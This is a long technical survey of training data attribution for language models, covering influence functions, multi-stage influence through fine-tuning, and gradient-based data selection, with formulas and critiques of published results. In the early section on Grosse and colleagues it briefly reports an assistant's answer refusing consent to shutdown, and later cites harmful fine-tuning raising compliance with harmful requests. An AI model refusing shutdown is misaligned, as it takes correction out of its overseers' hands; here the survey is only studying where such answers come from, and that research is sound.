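Grosse and colleagues compared the gradient of a query, usually a prompt with an answer, with the gradients of pretraining sequences. They computed all the gradients at the final pretrained checkpoint. Many of the answers came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the calculation used no fine-tuning data. The results therefore concern which sequences helped the pretrained model produce an answer, not why the fine-tuned assistant gave it.

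For five queries on the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC's estimates agreed with a direct calculation of the adjusted model better than the dot product did, and about as well as LiSSA's. The sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest shared words with the query, while those with the highest dot products had no noticeable connection to it.

The kind of match changed with model size. One query was an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top sequences included passages about Anglican bishops and Israeli coalition politics, which shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. For the largest, the top sequence came from a novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to leave its computer, Hal, behind. But even in large models, a sequence had significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer.

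Influence was also spread widely, so a list of top documents shows only a few of the many contributions to an answer. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12–52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For eight queries on the largest model, no sequence scored above 1, which means that adding another copy of any one sequence would multiply the answer's probability by less than 2.72.

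### Following a document through fine-tuning

To trace a fine-tuned model's output to a pretraining document, the calculation must pass through both stages of training. Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, worked out how to do this. Let θ₁ be the pretrained parameters and *H*₁ the curvature of the pretraining loss. Giving a document with gradient *a* a little more weight moves the pretrained model as before:

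dθ₁/dε = −*H*₁⁻¹*a*

The second stage needs a link to the first. If the fine-tuning loss *F* had a single minimum, training would reach it from any starting point, and pretraining would have no influence at all. In practice, fine-tuning usually ends close to where it began, and a penalty on distance can represent this. Suppose the fine-tuned parameters θ₂ minimise *F*(θ) + (α/2)‖θ − θ₁‖². At the minimum,

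∇*F*(θ₂) + α(θ₂ − θ₁) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, with *H*₂ for the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, gives

*H*₂(dθ₂/dε) + α(dθ₂/dε − dθ₁/dε) = 0, so dθ₂/dε = α(*H*₂ + α*I*)⁻¹(dθ₁/dε)

If *b* is the gradient of the final model's loss on a test question, the multi-stage influence is

−α *b*ᵀ(*H*₂ + α*I*)⁻¹*H*₁⁻¹*a*

The fine-tuning factor measures how much of a change made in pretraining survives fine-tuning. Along a direction in which the fine-tuning loss has curvature *h*, the surviving fraction is α/(*h* + α). With α = 0.01, all of the change survives if the direction is flat (*h* = 0), and a tenth survives if *h* = 0.09.

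The multi-stage formula contains no gradients of fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning data affect the score only through *H*₂ and θ₂, so a high score doesn't imply that the document's gradient aligns with the fine-tuning gradients.

Chen and colleagues' version agrees with this derivation. Their penalty lacks the factor ½, so 2α replaces α, and it covers only the weights that both stages share, since fine-tuning may add a new output layer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, give a formula with the same two inverse matrices but without the minus sign or the leading α. They point out that omitting a positive constant leaves rankings unchanged, but they don't explain the missing minus sign. Omitting it reverses the meaning of the score, so a high score in their version means that the document lowers the loss.

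### Tests of the multi-stage score

Chen and colleagues tested their scores by removing pretraining examples and repeating pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained one image classifier to tell birds from frogs and fine-tuned it on eight other classes, and pretrained another on the digits 0 to 3 and fine-tuned it on the remaining digits. When fine-tuning left the shared layers frozen, the scores correlated with the real change in test loss at 0.62 for the bird-frog classifier and 0.47 for the digit classifier. Replacing every inverse Hessian with the identity matrix lowered the digit correlation to 0.17, so curvature contributed most of the accuracy there. When fine-tuning also updated the shared layers of the bird-frog classifier, as it usually does in language models, the correlation was 0.40.

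The size of the scores varied with the task and the amount of fine-tuning. Their average absolute value was 0.055 when fine-tuning repeated the bird-and-frog task and 0.025 when the new task was telling cars from deer. In another comparison, tripling the fine-tuning examples and steps reduced the average from 0.22 to 0.15. Removing the 10% of pretraining images with the most harmful scores raised accuracy on the new task only slightly, from 58.15% to 58.36%, while removing a random 10% lowered it to 58.08%.

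Bao and colleagues made the method practical for language models of up to about 3 billion parameters by using EK-FAC for both curvature matrices. They first tested EK-FAC alone on a small model trained in a single stage. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with those from a slow iterative solver, compared with 0.22 for the dot product. This test measures how well EK-FAC approximates the formula, but the solver's scores aren't evidence of what retraining would do.

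In two pairs of pretrained and fine-tuned models, the parameters stayed near their starting points, moving by at most 8% of their original length. This makes the penalty a plausible approximation, though the small movement could have other causes, such as a short training run.

Their main test used BLOOMZ-560m, a model fine-tuned on many tasks from BLOOM-560m. The researchers asked it questions such as where a person was born and ranked candidate sentences by their influence on the correct answer. A good method should rank sentences stating the fact near the top. With damping of 10⁻⁶ or less, the multi-stage score did better than word overlap, the similarity of the models' internal activity, the dot product and a single-stage influence score, though even its best results were far from perfect. At 10⁻⁴, it was only slightly better than the dot product and the single-stage score.

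A model need not have learned a fact from a sentence that states it, and the most influential text can contradict the model's answer. In a case study by Bao and colleagues, the instruction-tuned model dolly-v2-3b was asked where fortune cookies originated and answered China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence says that they are not a tradition in China and that a very similar cookie existed in Kyoto in the 19th century. The article is on topic, but the candidates had already been narrowed by similarity of meaning, so this is weak evidence that the influence score itself finds relevant text.

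### Retraining or further training

Retraining a model without a document shows what the document contributed. When only the finished model is available, Wei and colleagues instead train it further to measure its sensitivity to the document. They continue training once with the full dataset and once without the document, repeat both runs with many random orderings, and compare the average outputs.

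The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose the component in the earlier example, whose gradient vanishes once it reaches full strength, is one the model can learn from only one document. Further training without the document leaves the component intact, so the measured sensitivity is zero, and so are the dot product and the influence score. But a model retrained from the beginning without the document would never acquire the component.

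Wei and colleagues show that the dot product and the influence function both approximate further training, but the influence function also includes the curvature. Neither requires the model to be at a minimum, although when it isn't, the influence function gains an extra term that existing methods leave out. In the experiments, agreement with the results declined less for influence scores than for first-order scores as further training went on, but first-order scores reached a higher peak.

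Fine-tuning usually trains the model on the new data alone. A standard influence score with pretraining curvature instead estimates the effect of adding a fine-tuning example to the pretraining mix, where the pretraining data still constrain the model. That effect may be quite different from the effect of fine-tuning on that example. TracIn-style sums over pretraining checkpoints have the same limitation. The multi-stage formula avoids it by using a separate curvature matrix for each stage.

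### Do influence functions work on language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA and compared the gradients of test answers with those of fine-tuning examples, not pretraining data. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones in the fine-tuning set and checked whether the example ranked most influential on a harmful answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of correct identifications for Llama-2. DataInf is a fast approximation to the influence function, and the last column is for a method that compares the model's internal activity on the test answer and the fine-tuning example without using gradients.

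| Harmful share of the data | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Similarity of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 25% | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| 8% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |

Picking at random would have succeeded about 8% of the time in the last row, so scores of 0.1% and 0.3% suggest a systematic error. These scores don't measure influence directly, though, because removing a harmless example might, in principle, change a harmful answer more than removing a harmful one would. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the examples that each method selected. Selection by internal activity gave better models on two of three datasets, and all the methods did about equally well on the third, a set of arithmetic problems.

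They name three causes. The first is that damping makes the inverse curvature matrix close to a multiple of the identity, which reduces the influence function to a dot product. They argue that this happens easily with LoRA because the loss is flat in most directions. However, by their error estimate, the approximation is good only if the damping is much larger than the greatest curvature. A few high-curvature directions can still change a score if the gradients are large along them.

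The second cause is uncertain convergence. The accuracy of the gradient methods fluctuated during fine-tuning, while that of the activity comparison remained high.

The third cause, which Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental, is that a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama-2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the model complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after the harmless data and 90.95% after the harmful data. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an influence score multiplies the parameter movement by the gradient of the answer, so equal distances in different directions can have very different effects. It is still a problem that many parameter settings can produce similar behaviour. The models trained on harmful and mixed data behaved almost identically, yet their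 parameters were 0.16 apart, further than either was from the original model.

Other results suggest that the gradient methods in this study were close to plain dot products. Wei and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between DataInf's scores and dot products was typically above 0.95. In Li and colleagues' own results, LiSSA often matched the dot product almost exactly. They did not test EK-FAC.

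Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that better calculation recovers much of the lost accuracy. They show that stopping a method like LiSSA early has the same effect as extra damping, which suppresses the flat directions most. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC estimate and refines it with repeated corrections from the Gauss–Newton matrix. It also uses EK-FAC to rescale each correction, so flat directions converge faster. ASTRA usually needed fewer than 200 steps.

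Wang and colleagues tested the scores by retraining models on 100 random halves of each dataset and comparing the predicted and actual rankings of the outcomes. ASTRA's rank correlation was about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when they averaged scores over several trained models. For an image classifier with convolutional layers, where EK-FAC's assumptions are especially doubtful, the correlation for averaged scores rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA. The scores became less accurate when they kept only the steep directions, so methods that save space by discarding flat directions may lose much of the useful information.

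The only language model in these tests was GPT-2, and establishing its ground truth took 1,000 fine-tuning runs. A rank correlation for random halves of a dataset is also weak evidence of whether the score for any single document is right. LoRIF has since computed curvature-corrected scores for a far larger model, but only for its fine-tuning data.

There is less evidence about pretraining data. Chen and colleagues removed pretraining examples and repeated both pretraining and fine-tuning, but only for image classifiers. Bao and colleagues studied language models, but they tested whether their scores retrieved known facts and did not retrain the models. A multi-stage score for a large language model may therefore help find documents worth examining, but neither study shows how well it predicts the effect of leaving those documents out of pretraining.

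## Which pretraining documents align with a downstream task?

To compare a task's gradient with those of pretraining documents, researchers need the original pretraining data and enough computing power to run the model forwards and backwards on millions of documents. Few have done this for large language models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data*, Han, Simig and colleagues (2023) used the comparison to study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. The model's parameters don't change when it does this, and ordinary web pages and books rarely look like such prompts, so it isn't obvious where the ability comes from.

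### Searching OPT's pretraining data

The study used OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and six classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or a text message is spam. For each task, Han and colleagues took 500 examples and put demonstrations (solved examples) in front of each one, four for every possible answer. The task gradient is the gradient of the summed loss on the 500 correct answers. The candidates were 2.5 million pretraining instances of 2,048 tokens each, about 3% of OPT's pretraining data. The search algorithm, ORCA-ICL, works in rounds:

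1. At the original parameters θ₀, calculate the cosine between each instance's gradient and the task gradient, and keep the 400 instances with the highest scores.
2. Train the original model briefly on those 400 instances, which gives θ₁.
3. Recalculate the task gradient at θ₁, compare it with the instances' gradients at θ₀, and keep another 400.
4. Train the original model on everything selected so far, which gives θ₂, and continue in the same way for up to five rounds.

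From the second round on, the two gradients come from different checkpoints. The new task gradient reflects what the already selected documents have not improved. Han and colleagues use several rounds to reduce noise and to avoid selecting only documents that favour one of the task's answers, which might happen with a single round. Their program processed four instances in each backward pass and gave all four the same score, so it effectively ranked blocks of 8,192 tokens. The search took about a week per task on 32 GPUs.

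To test the selection, they trained the original model for at most 125 steps on the selected instances and trained other copies on equally many random pretraining instances. The table gives the accuracy of these models on the task that guided the search. The last two columns show a control with no demonstrations in the prompts.

| Task | Random data | Selected data | Original model, no demonstrations | Selected data, no demonstrations |
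|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 75.87 | 83.15 | 46.82 | 46.83 |
| AG News (news topics) | 73.77 | 75.40 | 46.14 | 44.05 |
| Story Cloze (story coherence) | 65.25 | 67.47 | 50.43 | 51.39 |
| SMS Spam | 46.55 | 64.69 | 44.41 | 43.84 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 66.00 | 66.66 | 55.84 | 54.90 |
| TweetQA (checking answers) | 61.33 | 61.31 | 50.44 | 50.32 |

On the first four tasks, the selected data beat the random data by more than one standard deviation of the random runs. Data selected for one task often helped with others too. For example, the documents that best matched news classification gave 79.04 on film reviews, compared with 74.99 for random data. Without demonstrations, the selected data hardly improved results, which suggests that it helped the model use demonstrations rather than teaching it about films or spam.

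The control is less decisive than it looks because accuracy without demonstrations was close to 50% on most tasks, about what guessing would achieve with two possible answers. If a model is guessing, a modest gain in knowledge may not raise its accuracy. Han and colleagues also reported results for the number of rounds that worked best on each task, which gives the selected data some advantage. The gains mainly show that a high cosine can predict an improvement over as many as 125 steps, not just one. They are not evidence about which components changed.

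### What the selected documents had in common

The selected documents were no closer to the tasks in subject matter than random ones. Han and colleagues measured this with MAUVE, a score for how similar two collections of text are. For five tasks, the selected and random documents did not differ significantly in their similarity to the task, and for film reviews the selected documents were less similar than the random ones.

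If demonstrations help in-context learning mainly by showing the model which familiar subject a question belongs to, the supportive documents should share that subject. If the model instead copies the pattern of the demonstrations, through something like the induction circuit, documents on any subject could help. The MAUVE scores fit copying better, but this evidence is indirect because the study did not examine attention heads.

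The selected documents did differ from random ones in two other ways. For all six tasks, they contained more rare tokens. Long-range context also improved predictions of their tokens by less, which is surprising because a prompt with demonstrations is itself a long context that the model has to use. Han and colleagues measured this improvement as the fall in a token's loss when a smaller OPT model is given more of the preceding text. If the loss is 3.0 with about 128 tokens of context and 2.6 with about 1,024, the improvement is 0.4. The difference between selected and random documents grew as the context got longer.

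Han and colleagues attribute this to distracting passages in these documents, which make the model learn which parts of the context matter, as it must when a prompt has demonstrations with different answers. Alternatively, the earlier text may be irrelevant in many of these documents. Han and colleagues acknowledge that context can be hard to use and still teach the model nothing, and that their analysis is correlational. The search method may also contribute, because comparing gradients matches documents mainly on what the model still predicts badly.

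### Tracing answers to reasoning questions

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the pretraining documents that influenced a model's answers to simple mathematical questions. They used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens). Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved linear equations. Another 20 questions, used as controls, resembled the others but had the answer in the prompt.

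Ruis and colleagues used influence scores with an EK-FAC curvature correction, not plain cosines, and covered only the weights of the neuron blocks. They computed the document gradients and the curvature on the pretrained base models, but took the answer gradients from instruction-tuned versions, which follow questions much better. They left out the fine-tuning factor in the multi-stage formula, which amounts to assuming that every change made in pretraining survived fine-tuning in full. They used no gradients of fine-tuning examples.

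If a model learns a general procedure from a document, that document should influence all questions that need the procedure, even when the numbers differ. Ruis and colleagues therefore correlated the influence scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of questions. For the 7B model, the average correlation between two slope questions was 0.32. One control question was also about the slope of a line but included the answer (−22), so it required no calculation. Its average correlation with the slope questions was only 0.05. The average correlation between two factual questions was 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.03 in the larger one.

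The strength of this evidence varies with the task. For each type of reasoning question, Ruis and colleagues counted how many pairs of questions of that type correlated more strongly than any pairing of that type with a question that needs no reasoning. In the 35B model, 138 of 190 pairs did so for slopes and 34 of 190 for linear equations. They concluded that superficial features mostly explain the correlations for linear equations. In the 7B model, the counts were 120 of 190 for slopes and 84 of 190 for arithmetic.

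Layout contributes even to the stronger results. The highest correlations, up to 0.96, tended to occur between answers with the same steps in the same format. Two factual questions, about the chemical symbol for gold and the name for a housefly larva, correlated at 0.63, apparently because both answers are short sentences ending in a quoted word. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) also found in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* that gradient similarity follows the format of answers more than the task, although they compared fine-tuning examples with one another.

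### What the top documents contained

Ruis and colleagues next searched the 500 highest-ranked documents for the answers. They found the answer for 55% of factual questions in the 7B model and 30% in the 35B model. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. The sample did contain some of the missing answers, since a partial search found documents with steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these weren't among the top 500.

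The top documents for slope questions often showed how to calculate a slope. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice question about the formula. Such documents appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. This is the study's best evidence for the reuse interpretation, because the documents match the questions in method rather than in particular numbers. But a document that explains slopes also shares much of its vocabulary with a worked answer about slopes, and no one disabled any of the model's components to check whether it uses the same ones for both.

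Code and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were also much more common among the top documents than in the sample as a whole. Ruis and colleagues take this as evidence that code matters for reasoning. However, both were also overrepresented among the most harmful documents and ranked highly for the reasoning control questions. Code may therefore interact strongly with the weights behind these answers without generally improving the answers. This pattern could arise because two texts push a shared component in opposite directions, or because they share a layout.

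The rankings also depended heavily on the model. Although both models had trained on the same data, the average correlation between their document scores was 0.02 for the 36 questions given to both. Ruis and colleagues connect this with the earlier finding by Grosse and colleagues that larger models draw on more abstractly related text. Noise could also have lowered the correlation, since most of the 5 million scores are probably small. The two models agreed more on the highest-ranked documents. Ruis and colleagues identified 20 documents that explain how to calculate slopes. Of these, 18 ranked highly for the smaller model and 8 for the larger one, so at least 6 ranked highly for both.

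Ruis and colleagues tested their method by removing data and training again, but only with fine-tuning data, because repeating pretraining would have been far too expensive. On a reading-comprehension task, a 7B model's accuracy was 0.57 after removing 2,000 of 8,000 examples at random, 0.43 after removing the 2,000 with the highest dot products, and 0.38 after removing the 2,000 with the highest influence scores. The models' reasoning may also depend on rare documents missing from the sample, though they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

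### Relevance and influence

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) avoided the sampling problem by scoring a model's entire pretraining corpus, 365 million passages of web text. They compared the gradients of these passages with those of factual prompts at the final checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, corrects the gradients for curvature and then computes their cosine similarity. It also gives less weight to gradient directions the prompts share, because otherwise the top results tended to resemble the prompt template's wording.

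For a test with known answers, Chang and colleagues replaced the pretraining passages with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, some of which stated the facts in question. BM25, a standard search method based on matching words, found those sentences better than TrackStar did. But when they trained the model for one step on a retrieved sentence, TrackStar's choices raised the probability of the correct answer more. In larger models and with more training, the sentences that most influenced the model's answer were more likely to be ones that stated the fact.

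Many influential texts did not state the fact but seemed to reinforce general expectations, such as which names are common or what kind of answer a relation calls for. A passage about colleges in Ohio might make "USA" a more likely answer to a question about a college in Minnesota. This is useful to the model, but most people wouldn't call the passage the source of the fact.

Similarity of meaning is a poor guide to gradient similarity, even for short texts. *GradientSpace* (2025) measured the similarity of 500 pairs of sentences in two ways, using their embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) and their LoRA gradients in Llama-2-7B. The two measures correlated poorly. The experiment used no pretraining documents, but its result agrees with the MAUVE results for OPT. The slope documents show, however, that gradient matches can still be on topic.

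### Documents that built an ability

These studies all used gradients from the end of pretraining, or from the model after a little further training. Han and colleagues point out that the documents they identified are supportive only for the current model, and that others may have supported it at earlier checkpoints. The position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes data that contributed to an ability in the past from data that would improve it now. Data that helped form an ability may become redundant, and other data may become useful only once the model has learned the prerequisites.

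Suppose OPT learned to copy patterns from earlier in a text by training on web pages with long tables early in pretraining. By the end of pretraining, it predicts the repeated parts of these tables well, so the pages' scores depend on what it still predicts badly, such as unusual names, and not on copying. The documents that align best with a task at that point may therefore have had no part in forming the mechanism the model uses for it.

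### Progress towards the final parameters

A different approach is to compare each document's gradient with the direction in which pretraining eventually took the model. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, score training data by how much an update reduces the squared distance to the final parameters. If θ is the current parameter vector, θ* the final one and Δ the update, then

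contribution = ‖θ* − θ‖² − ‖θ* − θ − Δ‖² = 2Δ · (θ* − θ) − ‖Δ‖²

For example, if the final parameters differ from the current ones by (3, 4), the squared distance is 25. An update of (0.3, 0.4) reduces it to 2.7² + 3.6² = 20.25, so it contributes 4.75. An equally long update at right angles, (−0.4, 0.3), contributes −0.25 because it moves the model slightly further from the final parameters.

To score one example in a batch, Nishida and colleagues replace ‖Δ‖² with the dot product of the example's own update and the whole batch's update, so that the examples' scores add up to the batch's. In practice they have only saved checkpoints, θ₁ before the example and θ₂ after it. With *a* for the example's gradient at θ₁ and η for the learning rate, their estimate can be written as

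contribution ≈ −η *a* · [(θ* − θ₁) + (θ* − θ₂)]

This measure is also a dot product with the example's gradient, but it replaces the other text's gradient with the remaining change in the model's weights. Researchers can calculate that change exactly from saved checkpoints, whereas they have to estimate the average pretraining gradient from a sample.

Nishida and colleagues applied the measure to 18 training runs of the Pythia models, each with 154 checkpoints. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked at around 40,000 of the 143,000 training steps. For most of the first 70,000 steps, at most about 1% of examples moved the model away from its final parameters, but near the end 8–10% did. To compare subjects, the researchers scored 100 examples from each of 26 domains in each interval between checkpoints. Early in training, science and computing texts were common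 among the lowest-scoring examples. Later, books and literature were more common in that group, and science and computing made up a growing share of the highest-scoring examples.

The shift did not appear in every model. Among the lowest-scoring documents, it appeared in models with at least 410 million parameters, but in the two smallest models science and computing texts became more common towards the end of training. The highest-scoring documents followed no single pattern across all six model sizes. The method also assumes plain gradient descent, while the Pythia models were trained with an adaptive optimiser. When Nishida and colleagues retrained parts of the smallest model to check the checkpoint estimates, the estimates' correlation with exact scores was 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late in training.

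The rankings also depend on the choice of endpoint. Using the checkpoint at step 140,000 hardly changed them, with a rank correlation of 0.997, but using the one at step 30,000 gave −0.554. The negative correlation is less alarming than it seems because four of the five intervals in the comparison came after step 30,000, and in those intervals the score gave higher values to examples that moved the model back toward that checkpoint.

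Alignment with the final parameters also differs from alignment with a kind of text. When the researchers instead compared the training examples' gradients with those of held-out texts from one domain, the results depended on the domain, and the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently. A document can therefore lower the loss on scientific text at a given point in training without moving the parameters towards their final values.

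The new reference does not by itself identify a mechanism. Literary texts might score highly early on because they build components that the finished model still uses, or because they adjust how often the model predicts common words. Matlin and colleagues caution that progress in the parameters alone does not prove progress in a particular ability. Since squared distance is a sum over parameters, researchers could calculate the score for one attention head's weights and see which documents moved them towards their final values. They would still have to retrain without those documents to find out whether the head depended on them.

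## Does gradient similarity predict which data will help a task?

A document can align with a task without having contributed to the ability the task needs. But if high similarity reliably picks out data that improves a model, developers can still use it to choose training data without knowing why it works. The OPT experiments are encouraging because brief training on the best-aligned pretraining documents beat training on random ones for most tasks. Other experiments had more mixed results, and the answer depends largely on whether improvement means a lower loss or better test results.

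### Pretraining gradients and molecular properties

The most direct comparison of pretraining gradients with those of later tasks comes from chemistry. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained transformers on molecules written as strings of characters. The models learned to fill in hidden tokens rather than predict the next one. They saved 16 checkpoints over four passes through the data and fine-tuned each on 36 tasks, ranging from toxicity to quantum-chemical properties.

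At each checkpoint, they averaged the pretraining gradient over ten batches of data, which gives a vector *p*, and did the same for each task, which gives *t*. They then calculated a score called the PGM distance:

distance = ‖*t* − *p*‖ / (‖*t*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The distance between the two gradients did not reliably predict how well the models did after fine-tuning, although a small distance is supposed to mean that the gradients agree and that transfer will be easy. It correlated only weakly with the results of linear probes, which train only a new output layer on top of the frozen pretrained model. The distance also changed in a similar way over pretraining for all the tasks, although performance on them did not.

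The formula itself may be partly responsible. Squaring it gives

distance² = 1/‖*p*‖² + 1/‖*t*‖² − 2 cos(*p*, *t*) / (‖*p*‖ ‖*t*‖)

so the distance depends on the gradients' lengths as well as the angle between them. Suppose the task gradient has a length of 1 and the pretraining gradient a length of 0.1. The distance is 9 if they point the same way and 11 if they are directly opposed. If the pretraining gradient then shrinks to 0.05, the distance is 19 even with perfect alignment. The average pretraining gradient tends to shrink as training goes on, and its length is the same for every task, which could explain why the distances moved together.

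Sagawa and Kojima give a different explanation. They plotted the parameters of the last transformer block in two dimensions and found that fine-tuned models stayed close to their starting checkpoints. The pretraining gradient therefore need not point towards a good solution for the task. The plot is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional projection keeps the largest differences and a change that looks small may still greatly affect performance on the task.

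A perfect forecast of the pretraining loss would not have helped much either. The loss for predicting hidden tokens kept falling on the tasks' own molecules, yet performance after fine-tuning levelled off early. In a model with 4.87 million parameters, this performance peaked before the end of the first pass through the data. For 26 of the 36 tasks, checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss tended to give worse linear probes.

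This experiment tested whether the distance can identify the best checkpoint for a task. It used only one pretraining dataset, so it can't show whether the distance would identify the best data. Yao, Song and colleagues (2024) had introduced the distance for that purpose in *Fast and effective molecular property prediction with transferability map*, and their results were better. They compared the gradients of 12 labelled datasets in a randomly initialised network, without using a pretraining gradient. For each target dataset, they trained networks on the other 11, froze everything except the output layer, and trained a new output layer on the target.

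Performance on the target generally fell as the distance between the source and target datasets grew. This trend held with source datasets limited to 8,000 molecules and targets to 1,000, so differences in size do not explain it. Relatedness is not the only factor, though, because one dataset, PCBA, was among the three best sources for almost every classification target.

Yao and colleagues justify the formula by using the inverse of a gradient to measure the distance to the optimum. For a quadratic loss with one parameter, that distance is twice the remaining fall in loss divided by the slope. The inverse slope is therefore a reasonable measure of distance if the remaining fall in loss is about the same for every task, which is more plausible in an untrained network. Late in pretraining, the slope of the pretraining loss is small because the optimum is close, but the inverse of a small slope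 is large, so the formula implies that the optimum is far away.

### Ten bands of instruction data

Nayak and colleagues tested whether gradient similarity can identify useful fine-tuning data. As in the original LESS experiments, they compared candidate fine-tuning examples with examples of a target task, using gradients from four warm-up checkpoints of Llama-2-7B. The candidates were about 198,000 instructions with answers from the Tulu V2 collection.

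The five target tasks were BBH reasoning problems, programming problems, school mathematics (GSM8K), questions in nine languages (TyDiQA), and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. For each task, the researchers ranked the candidates by going through the target examples in turn and picking the most similar candidate still available for each. They divided the ranking into ten bands, from most to least similar, and trained a separate copy of Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each band. They repeated this with two measures that don't use gradients. RDS+ compares the language model's internal activity on the two texts, and the other measure compares embeddings from a separate sentence encoder.

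With gradient features, the nearest band gave the lowest loss on all five tasks, and loss rose steadily with distance. With the other two measures, the farthest band sometimes gave the lowest loss.

These conditions made loss easier to predict. The researchers measured it on the same target examples they had used for the ranking, and they used only eight for GSM8K. The training runs were also very short. With a batch size of 128 and two passes through the data, 500 examples produce about eight parameter updates, which is not far from the single small step that the score assumes.

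Gradient distance was less closely linked to test results than to loss. Models trained on nearer bands tended to do better on the tests, and the correlation was strong for four of the five tasks. But in the nearest band, data chosen by the sentence encoder gave better test results than data chosen by gradients on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher loss. When the researchers divided the nearest band into ten smaller ones, gradient distance still ordered them by loss, but their test results differed little.

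### A lower loss without better answers

Loss and test scores can diverge because a test usually counts whole answers as right or wrong. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.10 to the right answer to a question and 0.50 to a wrong one. Training on one dataset raises the right answer's probability to 0.40 and leaves the wrong one's at 0.50. The loss falls from 2.30 to 0.92, but the model still gets the question wrong. Training on another dataset raises the right answer's probability from 0.45 to 0.51 on a question with two options. The loss falls by only 0.13, but the model now gets the question right.

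The loss also depends on the wording of a sample answer. A worked solution to a mathematics problem contains many tokens that affect its style and layout, and a model can get better at predicting those without getting better at arithmetic. The GSM8K test checks only the final answer. This may be one reason data that lowers the loss on sample solutions does not always raise the score.

Nayak and colleagues express part of the problem as a mathematical bound. In simplified form, it is

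test loss ≤ *W*(selected, target) + *W*(target, test) + training error + joint error + sampling error

where *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that the points of one set must travel to form the other. The target examples are the ones that guide the selection. Choosing closer data reduces the first term only. The test may differ from the target examples, the chosen data may be noisy, or no single model may do well on all three sets, which makes the joint error large. The bound assumes a simple kind of loss that doesn't match language-model training, so it is better read as a list of ways for selection to fail than as a numerical forecast. It also concerns loss, not accuracy.

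### Larger budgets, newer models and smaller selectors

The gradient features looked better in another experiment by Nayak and colleagues, which varied the number of selected examples from 500 to 10,000 and averaged results over three training runs. Gradient selection gave the lowest loss on every task and the best test results on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro. RDS+ was best on GSM8K, and random data was competitive on the programming problems when more examples were selected. These results are hard to reconcile with the sentence encoder's lead in the nearest band, since the 500 best-ranked examples should be much the same in both experiments. The gradient features' overall lead may come more from the larger selections, or some of the differences may be noise.

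The advantage over random data shrank as the budget grew. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a larger selection has to include less similar examples. The gradient features also tended to select shorter texts than the other two measures did, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that longer texts helped those measures catch up.

Results also depended on how the scores were used to select data. The original LESS rule ranks each candidate by its best match with any part of the target. It consistently did worse than other rules on three of the five tasks, perhaps because it can select mostly examples that resemble only a few of the target examples. Selecting candidates for each target example in turn worked best when the selection was small.

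With four newer models, gradient distance still predicted the loss, but it sometimes correlated less strongly with performance. This happened on tasks such as BBH and the programming problems for SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 4B, which had trained on far more data for their size. Qwen3 4B did better on MMLU-Pro before any instruction tuning than after it, so no ranking of the candidate data could have found any that helped.

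The results also changed when the researchers replaced Tulu V2 with 200,000 candidate examples from Dolci Instruct, a newer collection. Gradient distance again tracked the loss. The researchers describe its link with test performance as less consistent in the main text, but in the appendix they say that the correlation was often strong and stronger than for the other measures. Selecting by gradients no longer gave the best models overall. RDS+ and the sentence encoder often matched or beat it on BBH, GSM8K and the programming problems, although it stayed ahead on TyDiQA.

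In another test relevant to the reuse interpretation, Nayak and colleagues used gradients from much smaller models to select data for Llama-2-7B. For two of these models, each with 135 million parameters (about a fiftieth of Llama's size), the selected data matched or beat random data on every task and sometimes beat data selected with Llama's own gradients. Data selected with a third small model, Pythia-160M, often did no better than random data.

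The small models have different weights and attention heads from Llama, so their gradients don't directly show which of Llama's components an example would change. The simpler explanation for their success is that the gradients capture properties of the texts that matter to many models, although similar circuits might also have formed in the small models and Llama. Success at selecting data is therefore weak evidence that a score identifies particular components that can be reused for the new task.

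### Training on several tasks at once

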